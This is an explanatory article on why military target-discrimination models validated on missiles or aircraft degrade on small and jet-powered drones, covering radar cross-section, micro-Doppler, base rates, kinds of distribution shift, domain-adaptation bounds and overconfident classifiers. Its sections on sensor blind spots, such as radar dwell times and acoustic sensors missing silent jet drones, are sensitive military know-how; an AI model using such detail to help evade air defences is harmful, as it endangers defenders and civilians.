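# Distribution Shift in Military Target-Discrimination Models: Applying a Model Validated on One Threat Class to Another, Such as Small Drones

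## What target-discrimination models do, and how drones differ from other threats

A target-discrimination model is software that assigns a detected object to a class such as missile, aircraft, drone or bird. Air-defence forces run it on data from radars, cameras and other sensors, because a modern sensor picks up far more objects than a crew can examine. Before such software existed, radar operators in the Second World War learned to tell bombers from fighters by the sound of the returned signal. Today engineers either write the classification rules by hand or let a computer learn them from recorded examples.

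A threat class is a group of hostile objects that look and move alike to a sensor. For decades the most important classes were crewed aircraft, ballistic missiles (which a rocket launches onto a high arc) and cruise missiles (which fly on wings, usually under jet power). Small drones have now joined them in large numbers. Armed forces call the detection, identification and defeat of uncrewed aircraft systems counter-UAS, and much of the equipment they use for it was originally designed to defend against the older threats. Whether a model that works on one threat class will work on another depends on what the sensors measure and how much the new objects differ from the old.

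### From first echo to engagement

When a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flies towards an airbase, air defenders follow a sequence of steps they call a kill chain. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means identifying the object. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes much the same work but lists identification as a separate step.

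A radar's signal-processing software compares each returning echo with a threshold and reports those that exceed it as detections, and nobody looks at the rest. Tracking software then joins detections from successive scans into a path, from which it calculates the object's speed, heading and height. It also predicts where the object will be at the next scan. Schmidt and Pronk point out that this prediction relies on knowledge of how the expected airframes fly.

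The main job of a target-discrimination model is to assign an object a class, such as quadcopter or bird, based on its radar track and echo. If an operator and a camera are free, the operator can check the label by pointing the camera at the object. *Countering Drones with Data Analysis* (2023), a thesis on radar tracks of birds and drones, says poor radar classification endangers a force because cameras and operators are scarce.

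Identification determines who an object belongs to. Larger drones can carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but most quadcopters lack the payload or power for one, according to *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024). Identifying them therefore depends on procedures and human judgement. The type label also helps less with drones than with aircraft. A Russian Su-35 fighter has a fairly narrow set of missions, whereas a quadcopter may be filming, carrying explosives or returning to a neighbouring friendly unit.

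A person normally decides whether to engage, weighing the target's class and identity and the rules of engagement before authorising a gun, a missile or a jammer. Some products could engage without human approval. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS*, a trade-press survey, Dane Pigott, chief executive of the weapons maker Kinard Technologies, described one as capable of full autonomy but designed to require permission to fire. After the engagement, the crew assess whether it worked.

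A person who approves every shot still decides only on the objects that the threshold, tracker and classifier pass on. If the model labels a quadcopter a bird and the display leaves out birds, that person never gets to decide whether to shoot it. There is also little time to correct such an error. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares drone radars and reports that they generally detect a small drone at under 6 km and recognise one at under 3 km. At 20 metres per second, about the 45 mph that a radar company's executive quoted to Inside Unmanned Systems, a drone covers 3 km in two and a half minutes.

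### What the sensors measure

A radar sends out radio energy and records what comes back. The delay gives distance, the antenna's direction gives bearing and elevation, and the change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives speed towards or away from the radar. The strength of the echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, or RCS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Introduction to Radar Systems* defines it as the area that would intercept just enough power to produce the received echo if the target scattered that power equally in all directions. In symbols,

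$$\text{RCS} = 4\pi r^2 \times \frac{S_{\text{echo}}}{S_{\text{target}}}$$

where $S_{\text{target}}$ is the power per square metre that arrives at the target, $S_{\text{echo}}$ the power per square metre of the echo back at the radar, and $r$ the distance between the two, large enough that the result no longer depends on it. RCS is not physical size. It changes with material, radar frequency and viewing angle, and RF Cafe's *Radar Cross Section*, taken from an electronic-warfare handbook, shows a single aircraft whose value runs from about 1 m² to 100 m² as it turns.

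A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section (RCS), so range falls much more slowly than RCS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists an RCS of about 6 m² for a large fighter. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) cites earlier measurements of 0.02 m² for the DJI F450, a hobby quadcopter. The fighter's RCS is 300 times larger, and the fourth root of 300 is about 4.2, so a radar that can just detect the fighter at 100 km can in principle detect the quadcopter at about 24 km. In practice, the quadcopter flies low, where hills block the radar's view and the ground also produces echoes.

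A target's moving parts add further frequency shifts, called micro-Doppler. Each rotor blade travels towards the radar on one side of its circle and away on the other, which spreads extra frequencies around the shift caused by the body. For a blade of length $L$ turning $\Omega$ times a second, viewed at elevation angle $\beta$ with radar wavelength $\lambda$, the largest shift is $(4\pi L\Omega/\lambda)\cos\beta$. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, calculate a shift of 13 kHz on a 24 GHz radar for a DJI Phantom 3, with 13 cm blades at 100 turns a second. The drone's body, flying at 10 metres per second, produces a shift of only 1.6 kHz on the same radar. Birds also produce micro-Doppler, from wings that beat no more than about 10 times a second in the same trial.

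Cameras show a target's direction but need a laser rangefinder to measure its distance. A visible-light camera records shape and contrast, which makes it the best of these sensors for identifying a drone's exact model. An infrared camera records heat, and small electric drones give off far less of it than a jet engine or a rocket motor. Fog, rain and dust degrade the images from both.

Microphones pick up the sound of motors, propellers and airflow. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a Ukrainian network of microphones on mobile-phone towers that tracks Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones by the sound of their engines. A single microphone gives only a bearing, its range is short, and the software needs a library of recorded sounds for comparison. Road traffic can also interfere. *EchoHawk* (2026), an open acoustic detection system, uses ground vehicles as its hard test case because their low-frequency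 harmonics overlap with those of drones.

Radio receivers detect the link between a drone and its pilot, or the video that the drone sends back. Good receivers locate both the drone and the pilot. They cannot detect a drone that follows a stored route without transmitting, or one that trails a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link.

### Six flying objects compared

The best-known attack drone is the Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It weighs 200 kg and has a piston engine and a top speed of about 185 km/h, according to H I Sutton's *Russian Shahed / Geran Strike Drones*. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) describes its radar cross-section as modest and poorly matched to defences tuned to faster, higher targets. In the table, the Shahed represents fixed-wing attack drones. The speeds and heights for missiles and crewed aircraft are order-of-magnitude figures,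 which are enough for this comparison.

| Object | Speed | Height | Radar cross-section | Heat | Flight path | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Thousands of km/h | Above the atmosphere at longer ranges | About 0.5 m² (missiles in general) | Intense while the rocket burns | High arc | RF Cafe |
| Cruise missile | Hundreds of km/h or more | Very low or very high | About 0.5 m² (missiles in general) | Jet engine | Manoeuvres to shorten its exposure | RF Cafe; Schmidt and Pronk |
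| Crewed aircraft | Hundreds of km/h | Up to 10 km and more | 1 m² (light aircraft), 6 m² (large fighter), 40 m² (medium airliner) | Jet or piston engine | Steady legs and patrol patterns | MIT Lincoln Laboratory; Watling and Bronk |
| Fixed-wing attack drone (Shahed-136) | Up to about 185 km/h | Low | Modest | Small piston engine | Straight legs between programmed waypoints | H I Sutton; Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance; Watling and Bronk |
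| Small quadcopter | Up to about 36 km/h in one trial; under 185 km/h by US definition | Mostly below 100 m | 0.01–0.1 m² | Little: electric motors | Hovers, drops, turns sharply | Rahman and Robertson; Gong and colleagues; Schmidt and Pronk |
| Bird | Up to about 36 km/h in the same trial | Similar to small drones | 0.001–0.01 m² | Body warmth | Irregular, at times like a drone's | Rahman and Robertson; MIT Lincoln Laboratory; Gong and colleagues |

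The last two rows, for small drones and birds, are nearly the same. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's range for birds ends where Gong and colleagues' range for small drones begins, and Rahman and Robertson use a single radar cross-section, about 0.01 m², for a typical drone or bird. Speed and height do not distinguish them either. A missile, by contrast, returns at least 50 times as much radar energy as a bird and flies many times faster, so a simple speed threshold is enough to tell them apart.

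Gong and colleagues list three adjustments that designers make to traditional air-defence radars to filter out birds and other clutter: they tilt the beam upwards, raise the minimum speed and raise the minimum echo strength. A hypothetical minimum speed of 300 km/h would remove birds and keep missiles and fast jets, but it would also remove quadcopters and Shahed drones. Lowering the minimum would bring back the drones along with other slow-moving objects. Watling and Bronk, who watched air-defence systems track drones in Britain and the United States, report a cluttered display, many false returns and a much heavier workload for the crew.

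Some radar measurements can help distinguish a quadcopter from a bird, but they are harder to collect than average echo strength, which is similar for both. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) cites measurements in which the two echoes fluctuate differently over time, but establishing that difference takes many looks. Micro-Doppler distinguishes them better, but its signal is much fainter. Propeller echoes are 20 to 25 decibels (about 100 to 300 times) weaker than the body's. Because detection range scales with the fourth root of echo strength, a radar would detect the blades at only a quarter to a third of the distance at which it detects the body, unless it gains sensitivity by staring for longer.

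A radar also has to dwell on a quadcopter long enough to record its micro-Doppler. Gong and colleagues compared radars with different dwell times. The one with a dwell of 2.7 milliseconds, in which a rotor at 100 turns a second completes about a quarter of a turn, recorded almost no micro-Doppler. With longer dwells, the radar updates its tracks less often. A radar that scans fast to keep up with missiles therefore loses some of the evidence that distinguishes a quadcopter from a bird.

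Attack drones fall in between, and they are changing. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 km/h and an altitude of 5,000 metres (Defence Industry Europe, *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*). A Ukrainian air-defence officer told a military news outlet that the Geran-3, an earlier jet version, is easier to detect on radar than the piston model and vulnerable to shoulder-fired missiles (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*). For a sensor, "drone" therefore covers several threat classes, some of which are becoming more like cruise missiles.

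### Measuring a model, and three ways it fails

During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match labelled examples. Validation tests the model on examples not used in training. The model's validated conditions are the threat classes, sensors, sites and settings that the test covered.

Two rates describe most of a system's performance. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects, or of harmless stretches of time, that it reports as targets. Neither rate is very informative without the other, because lowering the detection threshold raises both. The detection rate also depends on distance. For a single radar pulse, Gong and colleagues give a required signal of 13.1 decibels above the noise for a 50% chance of detection and 16.8 decibels for a 95% chance. By those figures,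 a radar that detects a drone 50% of the time at 5 km would detect it 95% of the time at about 4 km.

The number of harmless objects in the airspace matters as much as the model's error rates. Suppose 20 drones and 2,000 birds cross a base's airspace in a week, and the model has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 19 drones but also flags 20 birds as drones, so more than half of its alarms are false even though both rates look excellent.

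Most learned models also give each label a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the labels are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the objects it labels "drone" with confidence 0.9 are drones. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse.

Misses and false alarms do different kinds of damage. In a miss, the system fails to report a real target. The classifier may have made the error, or a speed threshold may have discarded the echo before any classifier ran. In a false alarm, the system reports a harmless object as a target. Watling and Bronk saw an extreme case on a US exercise in March 2024, when a counter-UAS system classified friendly troops' personal radios as drones and knocked out all of a squadron's communications.

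The third failure is a confident wrong label. The system detects and tracks the object correctly but gives it the wrong class with a high score, for instance by labelling an attack drone as a light aircraft or confusing one type of drone with another. A low score might prompt an operator to check the object with a camera, but a high score does not, so the error carries over into the choice of weapon. A crew that mistakes a drone flying a stored route for a remotely piloted one may use the last seconds it has to respond jamming a radio link that does not exist. This error does not lower the detection rate, because the system did report a target.

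### Written rules and learned models

Discrimination software comes in two broad kinds. In a rule-based system, people set the criteria, the simplest of which is a speed threshold. Watling and Bronk describe a more complex set of rules that combines radio emissions with flight behavior. A drone that transmits steadily is probably observing if it hovers, and is probably a piloted attack drone if it flies a fixed low course. A drone that flies fast and straight without steady transmission is probably a one-way attack drone with a preset target. Older recognition systems also match features of the echo against templates, which are stored reference data on what each kind of object should look like.

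In a learned model, a computer finds the criteria in labelled examples. Most of this work now uses neural networks, which pass a signal through many layers of adjustable numbers. Gong and colleagues caution that deep learning can only use signatures, not supply them. If the dwell was too short to record the rotor's signature, no network can recover it.

Some systems combine the two kinds. In *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements*, Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay (2026) estimate rotor speeds and blade lengths from simulated radar data, then apply a few decision rules to identify the drone's manoeuvre, with 97% accuracy.

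An engineer can read a written rule and work out before any test that a minimum speed of 300 km/h will exclude a Shahed drone. A trained network's criteria are spread across thousands or millions of parameters, and in practice engineers can find where they fail only by testing the network on real examples. Both kinds of model rely on assumptions about the objects they will encounter, which are set by thresholds and templates in written rules and by the choice of training examples in trained networks. Combat investigations deal largely with written rules, and laboratory experiments with trained networks. Findings from one apply to the other only when the cause of failure is the same, such as a difference between the assumed and actual targets.

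### Why forces reuse what they have

Schmidt and Pronk observe that engineers can reprogram the search patterns of modern air-defence radars to look for smaller drones, but they consider purpose-built sensors inevitable for the smallest ones. Reprogramming is attractive because it is quick. Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports that US policymakers and defence officials want faster investment in counter-UAS. Colonel Andrew Konicki, who manages ground-based air defence programmes for the US Marines, told Inside Unmanned Systems, "If we waited for the perfect solution we would never field." The Marines field a capability and improve it in service, so some of the learning happens against live threats.

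Forces already own the older air-defense systems. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the US military spent $4.8 billion in 2015 on equipment usable against drones, most of it established technology such as the Patriot missile system and older fire-control radars. But firing missiles at drones is expensive. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* estimates that a Shahed costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. A short-range missile to stop it costs $450,000 to $1 million. Covering a long front is also expensive, because a traditional radar acquires small, low-flying drones only at short range, so a great many radars would be needed. New software on an existing radar is cheap by comparison, which makes it tempting to extend a model to a new threat class.

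Data is the hardest of the three constraints to judge. Watling and Bronk write that a library of drone sounds, with an algorithm that can tell them apart, is valuable intellectual property and hard to obtain. They also argue that the recordings needed for robust filtering already exist in Ukraine, so allies should have little difficulty getting them. Both can be true, because recordings from Ukraine cover only the drones that have flown there, near sensors that were running. Drone builders often change engines, shapes and radio links, and a force that waits for a full set of examples of the newest type will get them only after that type has been attacking for some time.

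## Why a test on one threat class does not predict performance on another

An air force that cannot wait for recordings of a new drone can judge a model only by its old test results. If engineers draw enough test examples at random from the same population as the training examples, the measured error will be close to the model's error on further objects from that population. That guarantee does not extend to a different population, where the error depends on how the new objects differ from the old ones and whether the model relies on the features that differ.

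### An invented example: sorting by speed

Suppose a radar sorts objects by speed alone. All figures here are invented. Missile speeds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 250 m/s and a standard deviation of 30 m/s. Bird speeds have a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 5 m/s. Engineers set a threshold of 130 m/s and treat everything faster as a threat. The threshold is four standard deviations below the missile mean, so the rule misses about 3 missiles in 100,000. It is also 23 standard deviations above the bird mean, so the rule almost never flags a bird.

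Then small drones arrive, with a mean of 20 m/s and a standard deviation of 8 m/s. The threshold is almost 14 standard deviations above their mean, and the rule misses every drone. The obvious remedy is to lower it. To catch 90% of the drones, engineers must lower it to 20 − 1.28 × 8, or about 9.75 m/s. Most birds fly faster than that, and the rule now flags about 85% of them. Thresholds in between trade one failure for the other:

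| Threshold | Missiles caught | Drones caught | Birds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m/s | 99.997% | 0% | 0% |
| 26.6 m/s | Practically all | 20% | 1% |
| 20 m/s | Practically all | 50% | 16% |
| 9.75 m/s | Practically all | 90% | 85% |

No speed threshold can reliably separate drones from birds, because their speeds overlap too much. A missile picked at random is practically always faster than a bird picked at random, but a drone is faster than a bird in only about 70% of such pairs. Even the best possible rule based on speed alone would mislabel about a third of an equal mix of drones and birds. The original test was sound, but it measured how well speed separates missiles from birds. Testing more missiles would make that measurement more precise without showing how well speed separates drones from birds.

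### Four ways the data can change

Let $X$ be what the sensor measures and $Y$ the object's true class. Their joint distribution, $P(X,Y)$, is the product of how often each measurement occurs, $P(X)$, and how likely each class is given that measurement, $P(Y \mid X)$. It is also the product of how often each class occurs, $P(Y)$, and how likely each measurement is given that class, $P(X \mid Y)$.

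Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation for the data-checking toolkit DataEval, classifies shifts by which factor of that distribution changes.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but their meaning does not:

$$P_{\text{use}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

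This kind of shift occurs when a camera model trained on quadcopters in daylight is used at dusk. The correct label for any given image stays the same, but the images are now dim and low-contrast, which was rare in training. The model may have learned to misclassify such images without this lowering its test score.

In **prior shift**, also called label shift, the classes become more or less frequent while each class looks the same as before:

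$$P_{\text{use}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(X \mid Y) = P_{\text{train}}(X \mid Y)$$

Russia's jet-powered attack drones show how fast class frequencies can change. *Russia's new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ukraine detected 1,500 of them in July 2026 and 3,000 in August, and that its air force put July's use at five times June's. That implies roughly 300 in June and about a tenfold rise in two months. Even a model with a class for jet drones would have labelled too many drones piston-engined in August if its scores still reflected June's frequencies.

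Prior shift can also make most alarms false even when the detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, there were 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties and nine missile attacks, according to a Pentagon advisory board quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If a model called 0.1% of those sorties missiles, a rate chosen for illustration, it would raise about 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones, so at least four in five alarms would be false. In a validation test with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, the same model would raise about one false alarm and up to 1,000 true ones. Even if it detected all nine missiles in Iraq, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one in 4,600 sorties, for half its alarms to be true.

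Prior shift is the easiest of the four kinds to correct if someone knows the new class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the correction is to multiply the model's odds by the new class ratio divided by the old one. Suppose a model that is well calibrated on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft gives an object a 0.99 probability of being a missile, which is odds of 99 to 1. With 9 missiles to 41,000 aircraft, the odds become 99 × 9/41,000, a probability of about 2%. This correction is difficult in war because the enemy chooses the frequencies and can change them overnight.

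In **concept shift**, the same signal comes to mean something else:

$$P_{\text{use}}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

Under the rules that Watling and Bronk describe, radio silence from a fast, straight-flying drone suggests a preset target. Once pilots steer drones by fibre-optic cable, the same silence may come from a drone under human control. DataEval describes a related case, in which a new vehicle variant looks like an existing class but belongs in another. The strict definition of concept shift also requires the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, to stay fixed, which rarely happens in practice.

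Weather alone can produce a concept shift. In the invented example, with equal numbers of drones and birds, an object moving at 25 m/s is about four times as likely to be a drone as a bird. If the birds have a 10 m/s tailwind while the drones hold a programmed ground speed, an object at 25 m/s is about twice as likely to be a bird as a drone.

A **new class** is the most basic change. For some class $k$,

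$$P_{\text{train}}(Y=k) = 0, \qquad P_{\text{use}}(Y=k) > 0$$

and a model without an "unknown" option must give every member of that class a wrong name. Before 2026, a Ukrainian classifier might have had classes for piston-engined drones and cruise missiles but none for jet drones. The Irish Times cites Ukrainian officials for a top speed of about 595 km/h, or 165 m/s, which the invented 130 m/s rule would label a missile. The body shape is converging too: The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* describes the newest type as tubular and closer to a cruise missile than to earlier Gerans. The wrong label might do little harm here, since Ukraine mostly uses surface-to-air missiles and fighter jets against jet drones anyway, although its missiles are in short supply.

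Jet drones also sound different from piston-engine drones. Ukrainians compare the piston engine to a moped and the jet to the whoosh of an aeroplane, so a sound classifier trained on piston engines could plausibly label a jet drone "aircraft". Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that some acoustic sensors may miss jet drones on a silent final approach. Retraining the classifier would not help in that case, because it would receive no sound to classify.

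*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes new classes that are semantically close to the known ones as generally harder to detect than those that are far away. Small drones are close to birds in speed and echo strength, and jet drones are close to cruise missiles, so counter-UAS operators face the harder case with both kinds of drone.

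Real deployments combine these changes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too simple for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other. Moving a missile-defence model to small drones involves all four changes: speeds and echoes differ, classes occur at different frequencies, old signals have new meanings, and the drones belong to a class that was absent from training.

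### What the Ben-David bound guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on how badly a model can do after such a move. They call the old data the source domain and the new data the target domain, where "target" has nothing to do with military targets. For any rule $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible rules,

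$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus a measure of how different the two sets of inputs are, plus the combined error of the single rule that does best on both datasets together. For finite samples, the bound has another term that shrinks as the samples grow.

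The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the old test result. The second compares the inputs without looking at their labels. Take two rules from the family and count how often they disagree on the old data and how often on the new. The largest gap between those two frequencies, over all pairs of rules, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, which runs from 0 to 1. The third term is

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

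the combined error of the single rule, $h^*$, that does best on both sets together.

On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the new data exceeds their disagreement on the old data by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up proves the bound.

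This bound may guarantee little, as an example with the invented speeds shows. Suppose the old data are half missiles and half birds, the new data are half drones and half birds, and the family contains all rules with a single speed threshold. The 130 m/s rule has practically zero error on the old data. Half the old objects fly faster than 130 m/s and practically none of the new ones do, so the second term is 0.5. The best compromise threshold is about 23 m/s, with a combined error of about 0.38. These terms add up to 0.88, so the bound limits the error on the new data to 88%. The actual error is 50%, the same as a coin toss, because the rule misses every drone and correctly passes every bird.

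Even that weak limit depends on the birds, which appear in both sets. Without them, the inputs would barely overlap and the second term would be close to its maximum of 1. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) states that when the data have no overlap, the new error is at most the old error plus 1 plus $\lambda$. This limit gives no information because an error rate can never exceed 1.

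An air force also cannot compute the whole bound in advance. It has $\varepsilon_S$ from the old test, and it can estimate the second term from unlabelled recordings by training a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones and measuring its accuracy. But estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples of the new class, which the force lacks. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a related gap in later bounds that include a separate term for concept shift. If no training object flew at 20 m/s, the training data do not determine how an object at that speed should be labelled, so the concept shift for that object is undefined. They redefine the shift by comparing each new object mainly with the nearest old ones. They can then estimate it from samples, but both the old and the new samples need labels.

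The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a large bound does not prove that a model will fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result about every learning method that uses labelled old data and unlabelled new data. If the old and new inputs may differ greatly, or if there may be no single rule that works well on both, then each such method will, in at least one case, have at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the new objects. This holds even if the correct label for each input never changes.

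Suppose a force has labelled tracks of missiles and birds, and unlabelled tracks of unfamiliar objects moving at 60 m/s. These objects could be attack drones or harmless light aircraft, and the recordings would be identical in either case. A learning method would therefore produce the same rule in both cases, and that rule would be wrong in one case about every unfamiliar object it got right in the other. More computing power or more missile tracks would not help. Only labels for the new objects, or outside knowledge about them, can settle which case is true. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a related theorem, which shows that learning can fail even when the training set may contain infinitely many different examples, if none of them come from the region that matters.

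Engineers have tried two ways around the missing labels. One is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases with almost the same measures of difference between old and new data, but reweighting brings the error close to zero in one and close to 100% in the other. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that the method does not apply where the old data fail to cover the new. For example, if a set of missile tracks includes none at 20 m/s, reweighting cannot fill that gap.

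The other way is to transform both sets of data until they look alike, then apply the old rule. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a one-dimensional example how this can fail. Old inputs lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they exceed −½. New inputs lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both sets perfectly. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1. They now look identical, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any rule's errors on the two sets therefore add up to 100%, so the better it does on the old data, the worse it does on the new. The alignment reduced the second term of the bound to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

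### How a classifier can be confident about an unknown object

A crew might hope that the model would at least report low confidence when a new kind of object appears. The usual last step of a neural-network classifier works against that hope. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into confidences:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

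A closed-set classifier has no "unknown" option, and its confidence scores always add up to 1. It must therefore divide all its confidence among the classes on its list, even if the object belongs to none of them.

Suppose the classes are missile, aircraft and bird, and a quadcopter gets raw scores of 1, 2 and 6. Softmax turns these into 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%, and the display shows a bird with 98% confidence. This means only that if the object is a missile, an aircraft or a bird, it is almost certainly a bird. Softmax also discards evidence that might have warned the crew. Only the differences between scores affect the percentages, so scores of −9, −8 and −4 give the same result. An object that fits "bird" badly and the other classes even worse can therefore be shown with the same confidence as a perfect bird.

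Some neural networks provably give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the network's class scores generally grow in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. For almost every starting input, the confidence in one class approaches 100%.

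Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such simple accounts describe deep networks on complex tasks poorly. According to the paper, confidence depends on how strongly an input shows the features that distinguished the training classes and how familiar their combination is. A deep network may respond only weakly to an input with none of those features. This may reduce false confidence about truly strange objects, but much less so for a small drone, which shares its speed, size and echo strength with birds. A closed-set model can therefore be confident about an unknown object, but a test on known classes does not show whether it will be. Whether other designs, or other uses of the scores, can reveal unknown objects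 in service is a separate problem.

### Shortcuts, and models that differ only when the data shift

The speed example had one feature, which everyone could see. A neural network learns its features from thousands of possibilities, and these may include ones that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position instead of shape.

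An ordinary test could not have exposed this, because engineers usually split one collection of recordings at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern appears in both. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

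The same thing could easily happen with radar. Suppose a team records its drones on three days at a test range and its birds over several months at a nature reserve. A network can then tell the two apart by the ground echoes of each site, and it would score near-perfect accuracy on a random split of the recordings. Also recording birds at the range and drones at the reserve would break the link between site and class, but adding more recordings of each at its original site would not.

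Underspecification is a different problem, in which a training procedure can produce many models that have equally good test results but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. On the standard test they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, too small a difference to choose between them. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a copy's standard score and its score on the altered images.

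The spread of 2.4 points is small compared with the drop that all the copies shared, from 75.9% to an average of 19.7%. The shift caused most of that drop, and the choice of seed only added uncertainty about its size. The result matters more for what a certificate covers, because if a supplier retrains an approved model on the same data with a new seed, the old test will give the same score, but the model may behave differently under shift.

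In another experiment, closer to a change of sensor, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that finds diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a camera type absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had almost equally well-calibrated confidence on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. A military team choosing between two such models would have no reason to prefer either if it checked calibration only on its existing radar.

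Comparing copies of the model can help distinguish the two problems. If all of them fail on the same objects, the training data probably rewarded a wrong rule, but if they fail on different objects, the data left the choice of rule open. The comparison requires some recordings from outside the validated conditions.

### When transfer should work

A model may still work on a new threat class. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) argue that the Ben-David bound is often far too pessimistic. Their example is a network that tells cats from dogs, trained on pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in use, another classifier can perfectly distinguish the new pictures from the old ones. The difference term can then reach its maximum, even though nobody expects the network to fail.

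They prove that a model transfers if two conditions hold. Both the true rule and the learned rule must depend on only a few features, and the old and new data must have matching distributions of those features. Everything else may differ without limit. If the rules use $k$ of $n$ available features, the number of training examples needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ is of the order of

$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}$$

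apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the complexity of rules on any $k$ features. The number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a radar can record a great many irrelevant ones at little cost.

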